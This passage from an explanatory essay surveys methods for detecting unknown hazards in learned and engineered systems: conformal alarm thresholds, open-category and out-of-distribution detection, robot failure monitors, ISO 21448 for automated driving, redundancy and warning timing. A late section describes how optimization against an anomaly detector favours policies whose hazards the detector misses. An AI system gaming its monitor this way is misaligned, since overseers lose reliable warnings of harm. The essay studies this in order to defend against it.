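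It does show how demanding the task is when a single miss causes a very large loss. Suppose a detector with these error rates watched policy B in the plant and could stop a run before a leak. In 1,000 runs it would give about 499 false alarms and catch 1.9 of the two expected leaks. The missed leaks would still add an average loss of 10 per run, twenty times policy A's expected loss. B would become the better policy only if the detector missed fewer than about one leak in 770, even if false alarms caused no loss.

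*Change-point detection* looks for a shift in a stream of inputs instead of judging each one separately. A standard method compares the latest $k$ inputs with the $k$ before them and raises an alarm if the two groups differ too much. Pooling the inputs makes small shifts easier to notice, but the alarm can come about $k$ steps late. A car that takes ten readings a second and compares groups of 50 would travel 150 metres at motorway speed before it had a full group of new readings. The method also can't detect Policy B's leak, because the leak rate is the same from the first run.

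### Setting the alarm without examples of the unknown

False alarms are fairly easy to limit. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) takes the highest anomaly score from each of 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the largest of these scores. If the next successful run comes from the same distribution, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. This technique, called *conformal prediction*, uses the same leave-one-out argument as the scenario approach. The limit is an average over runs, so the false alarms could all fall in one kind of situation, such as work in poor light.

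Missed alarms are harder to limit, because the designer would need to know how the unknown cases score. Dietterich (2021) points out in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* that nobody has labelled examples of these cases.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found a partial solution. *Open-category detection* means recognising inputs from categories that were absent from the training data. Their method needs a clean sample of familiar cases and a mixed sample in which a fraction $f$ of the cases are novel, though nobody has to know which ones. Let $F_0$, $F_m$ and $F_a$ be the shares of familiar, mixed and novel cases with a score of at most $x$. Because the mixed sample is a blend of the other two,

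$$F_a(x)=\frac{F_m(x)-(1-f)F_0(x)}{f}.$$

The designer can therefore estimate how novel cases score without identifying any of them, and set the threshold so that only 5 per cent of them fall below it. With enough data, this guarantee holds even if the detector is poor, but a poor detector gives more false alarms. On six standard data sets, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6 to 26.9 per cent.

The amount of data needed grows roughly with $1/f^2$. With that threshold, to be 95 per cent confident of catching at least 90 per cent of novel cases, each sample needs about

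$$874\left(\frac{2-f}{f}\right)^2$$

cases. If a tenth of the mixed cases are novel, this is about 315,000. If novel cases are as rare as the leak, it is about 870 million. The formula is very cautious. In simulations with 10,000 cases, it would have asked for 45 to 636 times as many to guarantee the detection rates that Liu and colleagues observed. But even if the plant needed 636 times fewer runs, the mixed sample would contain about 2,700 leaks.

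The designer also has to know $f$, or at least an upper limit on it. In the experiments, overestimating $f$ by one percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points. Dietterich's 2021 talk describes a way to estimate $f$ from data, but the estimate is guaranteed to be a lower limit, and the detection guarantee needs an upper limit.

### When is detection learnable?

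*Out-of-distribution detection* is the task of recognising novel inputs after learning only from familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call it learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the sample grows, for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration. They prove that this is impossible if the pairs are unrestricted, because familiar and novel inputs may overlap. Even without overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

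Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They also consider a weaker kind of learning, in which the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector, but nobody can say in advance how much data it will need.

| Assumption | Learnable eventually? | Learnable from a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs do not overlap | No | No |
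| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and either distribution is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar inputs have a density and fill a convex region | Yes | No |

In the second row, novel inputs are always more than a distance $d$ from familiar ones, so the system can accept everything within $d$ of a recorded familiar input and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the records cover more of the familiar region. Without a minimum distance, an unrecorded input close to the recorded ones could be either familiar or novel. The designer has to supply $d$ because the data contain no novel inputs from which to estimate it.

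These results may explain why detectors do well on benchmarks despite the impossibility theorems. Benchmark designers often choose novel images that differ clearly from the familiar ones, and Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable in such cases. The data a system sees before a catastrophe may not differ as clearly from the data it already knows.

### Hazards that leave no trace in the sensors

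All these methods work from what the sensors record. For any alarm rule,

$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{hazard})\;\le\;P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no hazard})+\mathrm{TV},$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of sensor readings with and without the hazard. If the readings have the same distribution in both cases, TV is zero and the detector catches hazards no more often than it gives false alarms. Better algorithms and more data cannot change this.

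Suppose that no sensor in the plant measures the strain on the weak part, and that pressure and temperature stay normal until the leak. A detector trained on policy A might still raise an alarm the first time the plant runs policy B, because B produces unusual readings. This warning would be useful, but the detector would be reacting to the new policy, not to the weak part. Once the engineer adds 1,000 clean runs of B to the training data, the alarms will stop even though the part is still just as weak.

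### Failure detection on robots

Recent work tests detectors on robots, which act over time. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm if the robot's observations have been unfamiliar for some time and its policy is also highly uncertain about its next movements. They calibrated the monitor on 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones, then caused failures by changing conditions such as block size or a rope's starting position.

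| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals, most sensitive threshold | 91% | 65% |
| Both signals, stricter threshold | 72% | 84% |
| Either signal, most sensitive threshold | 100% | 5% |

With the rule in the first row, alarms for failed runs came on average 30 per cent of the way through the maximum run time, which is early enough to be useful in many tasks. However, Römer and colleagues chose the threshold type and other settings that scored best across the same five tasks, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. Their theorem limits false alarms on familiar successful runs but not missed failures, and it does not cover the threshold in the first row.

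Failure detectors can perform much worse when conditions differ from those used to calibrate them. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a robot policy's internal activity and predict whether the run will fail. The tests introduced new objects, clutter, different lighting and changed starting positions. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real robot arm with one policy, an existing detector scored 0.41. Adding deliberately altered scenes and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data raised this to 0.54, but predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. With another policy, the improved detector scored 0.81, against 0.77 for always predicting failure.

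The comparison is somewhat harsh on the detectors, since their scores are averages over nine alarm settings and always predicting failure does well only because more than half of the runs failed. Still, the first result shows how badly a detector can do when its calibration data no longer match reality. The remedy also depends on the designer thinking of suitable alterations.

A robot can also stall or drift off course while behaving consistently. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore describes a monitor, Sentinel, that checks separately for inconsistent movements and for a lack of progress. Policy B would pass both checks, since it runs smoothly and completes its task until the part breaks.

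### Unknown scenarios in automated driving

Carmakers have a formal procedure for hazards that nobody has identified. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards that arise even though no component is faulty, as when a camera cannot recognise an unusual road sign. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and has a separate chapter on evaluating the unknown ones. The 2021 draft states that a gap in a vehicle's specification may itself be unknown.

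Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and long road tests, and continue to monitor vehicles after sale. When they find one, they can improve the vehicle or restrict its use. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the aim is evidence that the chance of meeting further unknown scenarios is sufficiently low. Engineers do not have to show that none remain. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car meets such a scenario less than once in 10 million kilometres would require 30 million kilometres of driving without one. The test conditions must also match later use, and the standard excludes cyberattacks, in which an attacker chooses the conditions.

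A restricted *operating domain* makes this evidence easier to collect. A car that drives itself only on motorways in dry weather will meet fewer kinds of scenario, and its test kilometres will cover them more thoroughly. But the designer can define the domain only by variables someone has thought of, such as road type, weather and speed, so a hazard that depends on some other variable can still occur inside the domain.

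If the car leaves its domain or detects a problem, it needs a *fallback*. Under ISO's draft, the driver or the system either continues the driving task or brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, such as a stop at the roadside. The fallback does not require a diagnosis of the problem, so it can protect against hazards that nobody has identified. But something must trigger it, and there must be a state that is safe enough to wait in. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet road but not on a level crossing.

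An alarm is only the first step, because somebody then has to work out what to do. In his 2021 talk, Dietterich graded AI systems on the skills of organisations that run dangerous technology reliably. He gave them a B for detecting anomalies and near misses, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising solutions. Teams of people and AI got a C, a D and a D for the same three skills. These grades are one researcher's judgements from five years ago.

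*Redundancy* can reduce missed alarms if the detectors fail for different reasons. Two independent detectors with the error rates of the letter test would both miss a hazard only 0.25 per cent of the time, but at least one would give a false alarm in 75 per cent of normal cases. With three detectors, these rates become 0.0125 per cent and 87.5 per cent. If the detectors share a weakness, extra copies may add nothing. For example, the software company itemis notes that a second camera of the same type has the same limits as the first. Redundant problem-solvers work best when the system can check their answers. Dietterich points to programs that try several methods on a logic puzzle and can verify any solution they find, whereas a group of learned classifiers has no such test.

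### Exploiting the detector, and warnings that come too late

Critics can object that a detector is one more imperfect measure for an optimizer to exploit. If the designer subtracts the anomaly score from the objective, training will favour both policies that avoid hazards and policies whose hazards the detector misses. Liu and colleagues' guarantee does not apply here, because it assumes that novel cases come from a fixed distribution. They say such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary.

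The usual reply is to keep the detector out of training. Rajaprakash and colleagues do this by fixing the robot's policy before they train the detector, so the policy cannot adapt to it. Even simple screening can then help a lot. In the earlier example, the best-scoring of a million policies used a hidden hazard 48 per cent of the time. If a detector with the letter test's error rates first screened all the policies, and its errors were unrelated to their scores, the best remaining policy would use the hazard only about 7 per cent of the time.

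This separation is hard to maintain. Engineers naturally change a system that keeps triggering alarms, and if they repeat this until the alarms stop, they are training against the detector by hand. They could reserve another detector for the final test, but it would lose its independence if they used it to guide further changes.

The other part of the objection is about timing. A warning can prevent harm only if

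$$\text{detection delay}+\text{response time}<\text{time from the first visible sign to the irreversible step}.$$

Many evaluations do not measure whether the alarm comes before the harm. The surgical study counts a failure as detected if the alarm comes when the failure begins or later. This is a reasonable test of whether the monitor can recognise failures, but an alarm that comes after a surgical robot has cut an artery cannot prevent the cut. In the plant, if the first sign of trouble is the leak itself, there is no time to act before the harm, so the right-hand side is zero.

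A system that is unsure can gain time by acting reversibly. It can move slowly, make small changes, wait for new readings after each one, or hand over to a person, as the pessimistic agent does. This reduces performance, and some tasks allow no pause, since an aircraft, for example, cannot stop in the air while its controller collects more data.

The system also needs a way to tell which actions are reversible, and it will usually rely on its model for this. In the stormwater example, a controller could raise the water level in small steps and drain the tank at the first sign of trouble. According to the model, draining the tank would undo everything, but it will not repair a wall that weeks of high water have weakened.
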